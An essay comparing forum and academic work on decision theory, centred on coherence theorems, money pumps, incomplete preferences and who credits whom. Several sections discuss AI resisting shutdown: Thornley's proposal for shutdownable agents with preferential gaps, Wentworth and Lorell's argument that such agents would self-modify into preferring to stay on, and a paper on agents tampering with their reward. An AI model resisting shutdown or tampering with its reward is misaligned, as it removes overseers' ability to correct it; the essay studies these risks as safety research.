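A more sympathetic reader had found academia more pleasant and knew many ordinary researchers who published regularly. This reader said that getting into journals takes a great deal of "market research", but that this research makes the work stronger and more appealing. Dai saw it as a drawback. He thought academics stay within narrow specialities partly because that is how they learn which topics are fashionable and what referees want.

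## Money pumps and incomplete preferences

Dai trusted experts to judge ideas without referees, but according to Elliott Thornley, an Oxford philosopher who posts as EJT, one popular forum argument went unchecked for more than a decade. Forum writers had argued that agents that don't maximise expected utility will sometimes throw away things they value, so advanced AI will come to maximise expected utility. Many inferred that such AI would seek power and resist shutdown. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley denied that any theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid throwing away things they value.

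The standard reference for the argument is Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to switch to pineapple. The diner then switches to onion and back to mushroom for free, and ends up with the original slice and a penny less. Philosophers use the term *money pump* for a series of trades that an agent's preferences permit but that leaves the agent with something worse than it began with.

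Yudkowsky's second example is less obvious. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first preceded by a coin toss, since 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Suppose someone with these preferences will get whatever a switch is set to, but only if a coin lands tails. The switch starts on the certain million. Before the toss, she pays a penny to move it to the gamble. If the coin lands tails, she pays another penny to move it back.

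Yudkowsky noted that these were only "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". He thought the real argument was a theorem of Abraham Wald's, which he didn't know how to explain simply. Some readers drew a stronger conclusion. One, nominating the essay for LessWrong's annual review, called expected utility "a mathematical inevitability" for anyone who refuses to leave money on the table.

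### What the theorems prove

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences among lotteries (gambles with known probabilities) satisfy four axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z |
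| Independence | If X is better than Y, a chance of X (otherwise Z) is better than the same chance of Y (otherwise Z) |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y than Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse |

The theorem does not concern trades or losses, so reaching Yudkowsky's conclusion requires a separate argument that an agent who violates an axiom will incur losses. Money-pump arguments are meant to show this, but they depend on assumptions about how the agent handles a series of choices.

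John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents on the forums, had complained that critics of Yudkowsky's essay usually knew only this theorem and had not heard of the others. Thornley examined those too. Leonard Savage's theorem derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences, but it doesn't involve losses either. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. Wald's *complete class theorem* comes closest. It shows that an agent's policy maximises expected utility for some set of non-zero probabilities if and only if no other policy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

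### The egg and the album

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. The first is indifference. If you are indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to either will make you prefer it. The second is what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. If you can have a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, you may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when someone adds a dollar to the egg. An agent with even one such gap violates Completeness. The condition can look trivial because even an agent with gaps will choose something when it has to.

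A+ is the egg with the dollar, A is the egg alone, and B is the album. You prefer A+ to A, and have no preference between B and either of them. You start with A+, and someone offers you B for it, which you may accept. Then they offer you A for B, and you may accept that too. If you accept both, you have given away a dollar for nothing, and this can happen even if you knew from the start that both offers were coming.

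Thornley credits this money pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who suggested it in 1997. John Broome discussed a similar case in 2001, but Thornley's essay does not mention it. In Broome's case, Abraham can sacrifice Isaac or refuse, and neither option is better than the other. He sets out to obey, then turns back at the foot of the mountain. This is worse than refusing at the start, because Isaac now knows what his father was prepared to do.

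### Two rules for avoiding the loss

In August 2019 Wentworth posted "Why Subagents?", arguing that incomplete preferences need not leave an agent worse off. His agent trades only for things it prefers to what it already has, so it never gives up A+ (A plus a dollar) for B. He compared it to a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto, and thought that financial markets work this way. But if the agent starts with A and could swap it for B and then B for A+, it refuses the first trade and misses the extra dollar.

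In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson defends all four axioms as requirements of rationality, though he makes a weaker case for Continuity. His arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity assume Completeness, so they depend on his defense of that axiom.

Chang's money pump permits the loss but doesn't force it, since the agent could refuse either trade. Gustafsson fills this gap with two principles. First, whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available, so once A+ is gone, it can't be irrational to take A instead of B. Second, an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. Making both trades is irrational, so the first trade must be the mistake. He concludes that an agent should always avoid such first steps, and uses this requirement to build a money pump in which the agent must lose, given its preferences.

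Thornley denies that advanced machines must obey the first principle. His agent instead never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If it gives up A+ for B, it then keeps B. If it starts with A, it can trade A for B and then B for A+. It still has no preference between A and B, and would choose either if it had never turned down A+.

The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it turned down X to choose between Y and Z. At least one of these is not worse than X, or it would have taken X. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires the agent to take Z. This doesn't go against its preferences, because if Z were worse than Y, then by transitivity Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would have taken X.

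Thornley's rule is close to resolute choice, which Gustafsson also argues against. An updateless agent who pays Omega likewise considers possibilities it can no longer reach, so one might have expected forum users to welcome the rule.

### The dispute in the comments

Many readers did not welcome Thornley's post. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, called the title "straightforwardly wrong", arguing that the theorems are real and do concern a kind of coherence. He compared it to denying that voting impossibility theorems exist because their assumptions don't always hold. He also asked for a plausible example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley said he was working on one. He added that people could use the term "coherence theorem" however they liked, but that no theorem showed that agents who don't maximise expected utility must sometimes choose a dominated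 strategy.

Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing theorem himself. Whenever an agent had no preference between two goods, he said, he would swap them in whichever direction completed a money pump. Thornley answered that his own rule blocks this. Yudkowsky then compared the agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. Thornley replied that a rock counts as indifferent between all options, so its preferences are complete, whereas his agent can want many things and pursue them effectively. Yudkowsky added that agents are also dominated when they forgo free money. That is a good objection to Wentworth's rule, but an agent following Thornley's rule gets the money. Another reader twice asked Yudkowsky how Thornley's agent was dominated, but he did not answer.

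Other commenters looked for hidden drawbacks. The agent has to remember what it has turned down, and one reader wondered whether it could put that memory to better use. Charlie Steiner thought an agent that acts consistently with its past choices would eventually appear to have complete preferences. In reply, someone agreed that this would happen after a wide enough variety of choices, but said it might take a very long time.

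Thornley accepted one correction, agreeing that his rule should apply only if no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice. Suppose you own a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning $100, and you turn down $40 for it. The ticket loses, and someone then offers you $39 for it. Under his original rule, you refuse, because $39 is worse than the $40 you turned down.

The commenter DaemonicSigil found a stranger case, in which the agent's strict preferences are not transitive. The agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. If it picks C, it will later pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. It foresees this, so it picks A at once, and would pay a penny to do so. But without the later offers, it would sometimes pick C. The agent would therefore pay to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but pointed out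 that the agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had.

### Contracts that fill the gaps

In an entry for a contest on AI alignment, Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to build machines that don't resist shutdown.

Suppose a robot can make three chairs if its owners shut it down at noon (B) and eight if they wait until six (A). If it were indifferent between these outcomes, the chance to make a ninth chair by six (A+) would give it a reason to prevent the noon shutdown. Thornley would give it a preferential gap between them instead. The robot would still prefer nine chairs to eight when it stops at six either way, so it would still be useful, but the extra chair would not make it prefer the later shutdown.

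The entry prompted Wentworth to publish an argument against his own 2019 view. Nate Soares had persuaded him more than a year earlier that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates this with two people who must agree on a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

| | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
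| Value to David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

John and David receive random offers to replace their current pizza, and either can veto a swap. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They would do better to sign a contract before the offers arrive, under which each gives up his veto with some probability. They choose the two probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. If the contract moves 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, each of them gains 0.1 on average.

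Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them, by contract or by modifying itself. Thornley's robot might then acquire a preference about when it shuts down. They therefore dismiss the idea of using incomplete preferences to prevent such a preference.

They acknowledged several weaknesses. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and the argument assumes that both expect the same offers. It also relies on Wentworth's old trading rule. An agent that had the pair's joint preferences but followed Thornley's rule could swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni without a contract, if it knew both offers were coming.

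Two months later, Petersen (2023) replied with theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, having discussed drafts with both Thornley and Wentworth. He says his results show that, however large or complex the set of choices, no other series of actions would predictably leave the agent better off by its own standards. If so, the agent would have nothing to gain by committing itself to more complete preferences.

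Petersen also considered whether an agent's past choices could gradually leave it acting as if its preferences were complete, which forum writers call *trammelling*. A critic commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* thought his proposal merely "frontloads" the trammelling, so that it all happens at the start. Trammelling is a more serious problem for shutdown than for money pumps, because an agent could be impossible to exploit and still behave as though it preferred to stay on.

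### Bales's article and the shutdown papers

Adam Bales, another Oxford philosopher, reached the same subject independently. When Thornley emailed him a draft of his essay for comments, Bales replied with a draft of his own. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, appeared in *Philosophical Studies*. According to a summary by Harris, Bales rejects three claims:

1. AI will avoid exploitation.
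2. Avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility.
3. We can predict what an agent that maximises expected utility will do.

Thornley's rule is relevant to the second claim, and one of his comments helps show what is wrong with the third. An agent pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money and we might expect it to stop, but if it cares about the sequence of trades itself, it is getting what it wants. We can't predict its behaviour without saying what its preferences are about.

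Forum writers had already debated whether coherence implies goal-directed behaviour. Rohin Shah argued that it doesn't. Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the arguments still give some reason to expect such behaviour.

Bales's article soon returned to the forums. His institute posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 December 2023. An editor of the journal's special issue on AI safety shared it on LessWrong, in the post *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, because it dealt with questions readers there often discussed. The other editor, Dan Hendrycks, had commented on Thornley's draft and helped him post it.

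Thornley set out his proposal in full in *The shutdown problem* (2024). He states the problem as a theorem and uses it to argue for training agents to have incomplete preferences. These agents would have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long, a condition he abbreviates to POST. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, which he wrote with several colleagues, describes a way to train them. The researchers adjust the rewards so that an agent does best by choosing at random between longer and shorter runs, and they take this randomness as a sign that it has no preference. An indifferent agent might also choose at random, so the test for a missing preference is whether the agent keeps doing so when one of the runs becomes slightly better. Thornley posted a further paper on the proposal, "Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency", on both forums in September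 2025.

### What crossed over

Thornley's essay brought philosophers' work on incomparable options into an argument that had mostly left it out. In the comments, readers added a 1962 paper in which Robert Aumann developed utility theory without Completeness, and they rediscovered some of this work themselves. DaemonicSigil conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as if it picked one of several utility functions at random and then followed it. Thornley replied with a published theorem that roughly matched. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau (2006) had proved the related result that, without Completeness, a set of expected utilities represents the agent's preferences, instead of just one.

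Philosophers usually use money pumps to argue about what rationality requires. Bales and Thornley asked what machines will do, a question that was new to the journals and came from the forums. A machine might follow Thornley's rule even if Gustafsson is right that rational agents shouldn't. The shutdown problem also came from the forums' circle, where Soares and others described it in 2015. Work on incomplete preferences has also continued without reference to machines. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, published in *Analysis*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) examine a principle for comparing gambles when an agent's preferences are incomplete.

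Forum writers have revised the original claim only in part. Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) is much more modest than the claim Thornley attacked, as it covers a world without chance in which the agent cares only about the final state. But Wentworth had moved towards Yudkowsky's position on incomplete preferences, and in 2026 Yudkowsky's essay still referred to "a large family of coherence theorems". LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page lists Yudkowsky's essay and Thornley's next to each other, with 158 points each. A post from March 2026, "On The Independence Axiom", received 342 points. The title of an April post, "Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima", reverses the old claim.

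## Who cites whom, and what each venue adds

Ruth Chang's money pump took 26 years to get from philosophy to LessWrong. Other ideas spread faster, went in the opposite direction, or never crossed over. The table gives the earliest clear version of each idea in academic philosophy and on the forums. Counting looser precursors, such as resolute choice, would make some of the academic dates earlier.

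| Idea | First forum date | First academic date | Contact | Who got credit | Where it ended up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless choice | August 2009 (Dai) | May 2009 (Meacham's draft) | None known | Yudkowsky and Soares cite both | Central on the forums, marginal in philosophy |
| Functional decision theory | 2009, as timeless decision theory | 2017 (workshop paper) | A philosopher and a MIRI researcher wrote it up together | Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier, among others | *The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020 |
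| Objections to FDT | By January 2019 | By January 2019 (Schwarz's report) | Constant | Later critics credit MacAskill and Schwarz | Mostly blogs and forums |
| Impossible suppositions | 2009 (within Dai's theory) | By 1990 (Cohen) | Forum writers knew some of the philosophy | Soares and Fallenstein quote Cohen | Two literatures, joined by Kocurek in 2024 |
| Cooperation between programs | 2010 (Slepnev) | 1984 (McAfee) | None until 2012 | McAfee, Howard, Tennenholtz and Slepnev | Journals of logic and decision theory |
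| Taking money from causal agents | January 2019 (Demski) | 2014 (Ahmed) | Demski and Oesterheld corresponded | Ahmed, but not Demski or Armstrong | *The Philosophical Quarterly*, 2021 |
| Sleeping Beauty's bets | October 2011 (Armstrong) | 2009 (Briggs) | Armstrong had read Briggs | Armstrong cites Briggs | A technical report, after seven rejections |
| Incomplete preferences | 2019 (Wentworth) | 1997 (Chang) | Little before 2023 | Thornley credits Chang | *Philosophical Studies* (Bales), and still in dispute on the forums |

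Academics came first in six of the eight rows. This is less impressive given that they had a head start of several decades and that a search of a large literature will usually turn up a precedent. Who came first also depends on how narrowly one describes the idea. Academics were first with programs that cooperate with exact copies of themselves, but Slepnev was first with programs that cooperate by finding proofs.

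### Counting the references

A count of references gives a better idea of who was reading whom. The next table counts each work once, however often the text cites it. "Unreviewed" means the reference list gives only a blog, a personal site, a preprint archive or an institutional report series as the source. "Forum posts" are posts or comments on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum or the Effective Altruism Forum.

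| Paper | Works cited | Unreviewed | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2018) | 47 | 3 | 1 |
| *Cheating Death in Damascus* (manuscript) | 21, plus redacted ones | None visible | None visible |
| Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) | 42 | 9 | 0 |
| Neal (2026) | 41 | 6 | 0 |
| Sjölander (2026) | 14 | 1 | 0 |

Only one of the 165 visible entries in the five lists is a forum post, Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite. Even they mostly cite philosophers, although their theory grew out of forum discussions.

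The manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* may conceal some of the forums' influence. Levinstein and Soares removed citations in four places to hide their identities from referees. One of the removed citations was to the earlier work that FDT generalises, so we can't tell from the manuscript whether they credited Dai. They also say that FDT developed through "(largely unpublished) dialogue" among collaborators. If they meant forum threads, those discussions were already public.

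Oesterheld and Conitzer were much more willing to cite informal work. Their nine unreviewed sources include three MIRI texts, a preprint by Joar Skalse, and manuscripts by Ahmed and Fisher. But when they list theories that choose whole policies, they name Fisher, Meacham, Gauthier, McClennen, Drescher, and Yudkowsky and Soares, and leave out Dai.

Forum posts usually link to their sources in the text, so the same count would not mean much for them. They vary in how closely they engage with philosophy. Thornley's essay on coherence engages with it closely, while Demski and Garrabrant cite nothing on counterpossibles. Machine-learning researchers have been more willing to cite the forums, as in the infra-Bayesian workshop paper.

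Citation counts add a little evidence. In April 2025 PhilArchive, a sister site of PhilPapers, recorded 30 citations of Meacham's 2010 article. In March 2025 it had recorded four citations of Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper, which was the only work it listed as citing Fisher's manuscript. These counts miss blogs, including Schwarz's 2022 post on binding, which cites both Meacham and Fisher. Each of the two FDT papers appears in two of the three later lists in the table, Meacham's article appears in one, and Dai's post appears in none. Three lists are too few to rank anyone's influence, but they suggest that people now learn about this family of ideas from the FDT papers.

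### Two newcomers in 2026

Two of those lists belong to people who came to Newcomb's problem from statistics. Both repeated some of the forums' work.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. He imagines a town where someone predicts people's choices with 80% accuracy, perhaps from library records or bowling scores. You don't know what links your choice to the prediction. Neal thinks that learning the link, whatever it was, would show you that you should take both boxes, so you should take both even without knowing it.

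A predictor who is almost never wrong would have to simulate your thoughts in detail. Neal assumes that the simulation would be conscious, so you couldn't tell whether you were the simulation or the real person. If you give each possibility a probability of ½, and want the real person to be rich either way, then under causal decision theory (CDT) taking one box instead of two gains

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

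Much of this had already come up on the forums. MacAskill had discussed predictors who base their predictions on nationality, and seven weeks before the date on Neal's paper, the person who proposed the pragmatic version of FDT had distinguished such predictors from full simulations, as Neal does. Neal also discusses a philosophy student whom the predictor asks only whether she studies philosophy. If she knows how philosophy students choose, she can work out that her box is empty. MacAskill's readers had made the same point about nationality.

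Neal described the simulation argument in 2006, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson blogged about it in 2005, both before LessWrong existed. Neal finds it strange that philosophers, including David Lewis, discussed predicting people by copying them without asking whether the person choosing might be the copy.

He then lets the predictor run three simulations and go with the majority. If each version of you takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability

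q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real person expects $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). The best value of p is about 0.99983, which beats always taking one box by eight cents. Someone who must pick a probability without knowing which copy she is has much the same problem as the absent-minded driver, but Neal cites neither Piccione and Rubinstein nor Dai. He does cite Yudkowsky and Soares, and Oesterheld and Conitzer, but not Levinstein and Soares or Meacham.

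Arvid Sjölander, of the Karolinska Institute, wanted a common standard for comparing decision theories. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, he imagines a policy-maker who can get everyone to follow the same theory and wants the highest average utility. As he defines CDT, agents judge an act by its average effect on a population, while under his own proposal, "personal decision theory", each agent maximises her own expected utility. Suppose 70% of people get a utility of 1 from smoking and 0 from not smoking, and the rest get the reverse. If everyone's beliefs are correct, agents following CDT all smoke and average 0.7, while agents following personal decision theory each do what suits them and average 1.

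Sjölander's proof that his theory does best fails in Newcomb's problem, because there the theory people follow may affect the prediction. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing prediction if everyone follows CDT instead of evidential decision theory (EDT). With the usual sums, and a predictor accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, EDT does better when

Δ > $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001

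The policy-maker should therefore promote one-boxing if a change of theory moves the predictions by more than a tenth of a percentage point. This is a careful version of the forums' old question about which agents end up rich. MacAskill would say that this question tests how useful a theory is to follow, not whether its advice is right.

Sjölander complains that philosophers say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Schwarz and MacAskill made nearly the same complaint about FDT years earlier, but he doesn't cite them, or Yudkowsky and Soares, Meacham or Dai. He cites Levinstein and Soares as an example of the fault, for writing that "EDT gets these cases right, while CDT gets them wrong". He takes this to cover Newcomb's problem as well as Death in Damascus, but in their manuscript it is about cases like Death in Damascus.

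### Why academics rarely cite the forums

Journals may prefer sources with a fixed text and a permanent home, but it seems to matter more whether a source looks like a paper. Oesterheld and Conitzer refer to Yudkowsky's 2010 report by page and to the other two MIRI texts by section, which is hard to do with a thread in which the argument is in the post, the objection in one comment and the correction in another. They also cite a blog post about rock-paper-scissors on *Psychology Today*'s website, Neal cites Aaronson's blog, and Oesterheld's article on program equilibrium credits a forum comment. Philosophers' manuscripts are not especially stable either. PhilPapers dates Ahmed's paper on sequential choice to 2018, while Oesterheld and Conitzer date it to 2020.

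Hilary Greaves complained of vagueness, and Dai largely agreed. But vagueness does not fully explain which work gets published or cited. Armstrong gave exact prices for the coupon in his Sleeping Beauty example and was rejected seven times. Demski gave formulas for the contract against CDT, and Oesterheld and Conitzer still did not cite it. Levinstein and Soares, meanwhile, were published in a leading journal even though they admitted that FDT needs a theory of impossible suppositions, which nobody has.

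People on both sides care about prestige. When MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced that a journal had accepted *Cheating Death in Damascus*, it added that philosophers had once voted the journal the second best in their field. But Neal cites Yudkowsky and Soares's preprint instead of that article, which suggests that prestige doesn't decide what people cite. It may still affect what they read, but reference lists can't show that.

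Ignorance of earlier work is certainly part of the explanation. Slepnev searched for the wrong keywords, and a statistician who has never heard of LessWrong has no reason to look there. But Oesterheld had corresponded with Demski about money-extraction arguments well before 2021, so he knew about Demski when he left him out. The article gives no reason for the omission, but he may have thought that the two arguments were different enough, or that a forum post did not need a citation.

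The two groups also ask different questions. Neal notes that a predictor could easily copy a chooser that was a computer program, then sets the case aside because the standard problem is about human beings. Many people on the forums would consider that the main case. This difference probably explains most of the distance between work on counterpossibles and work on the five-and-ten problem. It doesn't explain the omissions in Oesterheld and Conitzer's article, where they explicitly ask for a theory that works for predictable programs.

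None of these explanations fits every case. When an idea did move from one group to the other, usually someone who already belonged to both, such as Levinstein, Oesterheld or Thornley, had put it into a form the other group was used to. This fits the evidence better than a general academic prejudice against websites, although neither working at Oxford nor writing a proper paper helped Armstrong.

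### What the forums contribute

Discussion moves quickly on the forums. MIRI announced the workshop version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* on 18 March 2017, and twenty days later it published a reader's questions about the paper with Soares's answers. The journal version came out in May 2020.

Forum writers and their colleagues at MIRI are also good at inventing cases. Levinstein and Soares explain in a note that they chose XOR blackmail over the older smoking lesion problem because it avoids two of that problem's weaknesses. The smoking lesion requires an agent who is unsure of her own desires, and it is open to the "tickle defence", on which an agent who has already noticed her urge to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking. Oesterheld and Conitzer now list XOR blackmail among the standard cases in which EDT recommends one thing before the evidence arrives and another afterwards.

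Thinking about programs has also improved arguments about people. A causal decision theorist might answer the Adversarial Offer by saying that nobody can predict her well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply with their example of a predictable program, citing a MIRI report by Soares and Fallenstein. The causal decision theorist would then have to say that no such program can follow CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory.

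Public objections may be the most useful thing the forums add. Anyone who reads Demski's Dutch book argument can also read Mennen's reply, whereas readers of Oesterheld and Conitzer's article can't check whether it fully addresses the referees' objections.

### What journals and academic habits contribute

Writing for referees can force authors to be precise. In the murder lesion case, Levinstein and Soares noticed that they could not simply let the lesion influence FDT's output, because FDT is a fixed function and a lesion can't change what a function returns. They had to add a separate stage at which the lesion helps to determine which algorithm the agent really uses. If that algorithm ignores FDT's advice with probability y, then advising her to shoot adds

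(1 − y) × 2 = 2 − 2y

to her expected utility. They could then say exactly what their answer assumes.

Academics are better at finding precedents. Yudkowsky and Soares used Gary Drescher's version of transparent Newcomb. Oesterheld and Conitzer trace transparent Newcomb to a paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, first published in the 1970s.

A stable version lets later readers check what a critic was criticising. Oesterheld and Conitzer specify the second version of Yudkowsky and Soares's preprint, as does Neal. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Dai's post by its web address, so readers who want to know what it said in 2018 have to rely on Dai not having edited it since. A preprint archive with numbered versions solves this problem without referees, so the advantage comes more from academic habits than from journals.

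Opposition also lasts longer in the academic literature. In 2010, the philosopher John Pollock imagined that the predictor bases its prediction on a gene, and that you can pay $500 for a test that shows which variant you have. He argued that you would take both boxes whatever the result, so you should save your money and take both now. Ahmed replied in 2014 that your choice is evidence about the box's contents before the test but not after it, so different acts can be rational at the two times. Neal sided with Pollock in 2026, adding that people resist the argument because a real predictor would rely on many influences, not a single gene. Forum disputes can also last for years, but a critic there starts at a disadvantage if most readers disagree, as Bentham's Bulldog found.

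### Duplicated, delayed and lost

Duplication was common but mostly did little harm. Slepnev lost some time on program equilibrium, but looking for a less fragile program led him to a better theorem. Dai and Meacham duplicated only part of each other's work, and the fact that they reached the same rule independently is some evidence that it deserves attention. Neal's and Sjölander's repetitions seem more wasteful. Neal could have started from seven years of objections to predictors who base their predictions on nationality, and Sjölander from two published criticisms of the word "outperform".

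The slow movement of ideas between forums and journals did more harm. Forum writers argued about coherence for years without Chang's example or Aumann's 1962 theory of incomplete preferences, and some of them drew conclusions about advanced AI from theorems that did not support them. In the other direction, Slepnev's proof took nine years to reach a logic journal in a form that covers real programs, though much of that time went into new mathematics.

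Examples of ideas being lost completely are harder to find. Fisher's theory was nearly lost: it has one recorded citation, and the copy that Oesterheld and Conitzer cite is on Oesterheld's own website. Only Armstrong and the journals have Armstrong's referee reports, so no one else can use any good objections in them. Sometimes an idea survives without credit, as when new readers learn about updateless choice through FDT without seeing Dai's name.

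All these cases are on record because somebody eventually read both sides. The table would not include an idea that a forum member and a philosopher both had if nobody compared their work, or a good comment that no one followed up. Nobody knows how many such cases there are.

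## Ways to connect the two literatures

Slepnev learned about program equilibrium by coming across a paper by Lance Fortnow. Forum writers and academics have also tried more deliberate ways of finding each other's work, and have proposed others that are still largely untested. The table ranks all of these methods by how much evidence there is that they help, starting with the best supported.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Who does the work | Main cost | Evidence |
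|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint authorship | Referees don't recognise forum ideas | An author from each group | Years of revision | Several published papers |
| Research groups with members in both | People who could collaborate never meet | Academics and their students | Salaries | A run of papers, mostly from one group |
| Forum announcements of papers | Forum readers miss journal articles | The author | Very little | Readers respond, but few academics see it |
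| Conferences and special issues | Disciplines are scattered | Academic organisers | Travel and long delays | Three meetings and seven papers, few of them on forum ideas |
| Shared test problems | There is no common measure | Whoever writes the questions | Checking the questions | Reuse, mostly by people close to the authors |
| Paid refereeing and published reviews | Referees are slow and their reports are private | Referees and editors | About $850 to $3,000 a paper | Good examples, no comparison |
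| New journals and proceedings | Alignment theory has no obvious home | Editors | Editors' time | Two small proceedings and a journal just starting |
| Archived posts | Posts can change | Authors | Very little | Mixed |
| Literature checks | People repeat old work | The author and a specialist | Some delay | One recorded failure |
| A glossary | People search for the wrong words | Someone who reads both literatures | Upkeep | None yet |

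### Working together

Joint authorship got functional decision theory (FDT) into *The Journal of Philosophy* and Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's theory of bounded rationality into the TARK conference. The academic partner doesn't have to accept the theory. Levinstein co-wrote the FDT paper even though he doesn't accept FDT.

Nobody has a list of joint papers that failed, so the success rate is unknown. Armstrong's seven rejections are the closest comparison, but he was telling philosophers that their question was meaningless, and a co-author might not have made them more receptive. Schwarz, in the referee report he made public, thought that Yudkowsky and Soares could probably have published their paper after more revision, without a philosopher as co-author.

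Collaboration is easier when people work in the same place. Vincent Conitzer directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University and supervised Oesterheld's doctorate. Their papers on taking money from agents who follow causal decision theory and on programs that simulate each other both developed ideas that forum members had also explored. Bales and Thornley both had links to the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, whose first director was Hilary Greaves, but each had drafted an essay on coherence before learning about the other's. The institute has since closed, and other measures that depend on a few salaries could also end.

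Announcing a published paper on a forum takes the author almost no effort. When Oesterheld did so in 2021, he named four people with similar arguments and answered readers' objections in the comments, but it was too late to change the article. An announcement also tells only forum readers about the paper, and does little for philosophers who don't read the forums.

### The Cambridge meetings and the *Synthese* issue

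In 2017, Yang Liu and Huw Price of Cambridge and Stephan Hartmann of LMU Munich began a series of meetings on decision theory and AI. DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* lists three, at Trinity College, Cambridge (28–31 July 2017), in Munich (27–28 July 2018) and at the Australian National University in Canberra (26–27 August 2019). The pandemic prevented a fourth, planned for Beijing in August 2020. In their *Editorial to "Decision theory and the future of AI"*, Liu, Hartmann and Price (2021) say they wanted to build a research community across disciplines and countries, and thank a Cambridge–Munich partnership and two charitable foundations for funding.

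PhilEvents' *Decision & AI 2017* lists Briggs and Joseph Halpern among the speakers. Armstrong had read Briggs's work on Sleeping Beauty, and Halpern had written about the absent-minded driver. Three other speakers, Ramana Kumar, Reuben Stern and Jiji Zhang, later wrote or co-wrote papers for a special issue that Liu, Hartmann and Price edited for the journal *Synthese*. Submissions were due by 31 March 2018, and the issue is dated 2021.

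It has seven papers, which Liu and colleagues list with their abstracts. None of the abstracts mentions a forum, updateless choice or functional decision theory. Oesterheld's paper has the clearest forum background. He studies "approval-directed" agents, which try to maximise the score an overseer gives them. Paul Christiano had put forward this idea in blog posts. If the overseer scores each act by its expected utility, the agent uses one decision theory to find the act that will score best, and the overseer uses another to calculate the score. Oesterheld works out which of the two theories describes the agent's behaviour in different situations.

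In one paper, Tom Everitt and three colleagues examine when a learning agent has a reason to tamper with its own reward, which is also a standard worry on the forums. In another, Kenny Easwaran classifies Newcomb-like problems and decision theories. The other four papers are about imprecise probabilities, causal networks, the timing of causes, and data compression.

The meetings clearly brought decision theorists and AI researchers together, but there is much less evidence that they moved ideas between the forums and philosophy, because Oesterheld already belonged to both groups and Easwaran had been writing about Newcomb-like cases since 2007. Hartmann continued the work with Jacob Stegenga of Cambridge in a project that ran from 2020 to 2024, according to LMU Munich's *Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

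### A shared set of Newcomb-like questions

Researchers can also share problems without meeting. In 2024, Oesterheld and several colleagues released a dataset of Newcomb-like questions for testing language models. In August 2026, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, including Conitzer, reused it in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* to study whether similar models cooperate.

They asked nine models to play a prisoner's dilemma against another AI agent. Two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. They told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and asked it ten times at each level.

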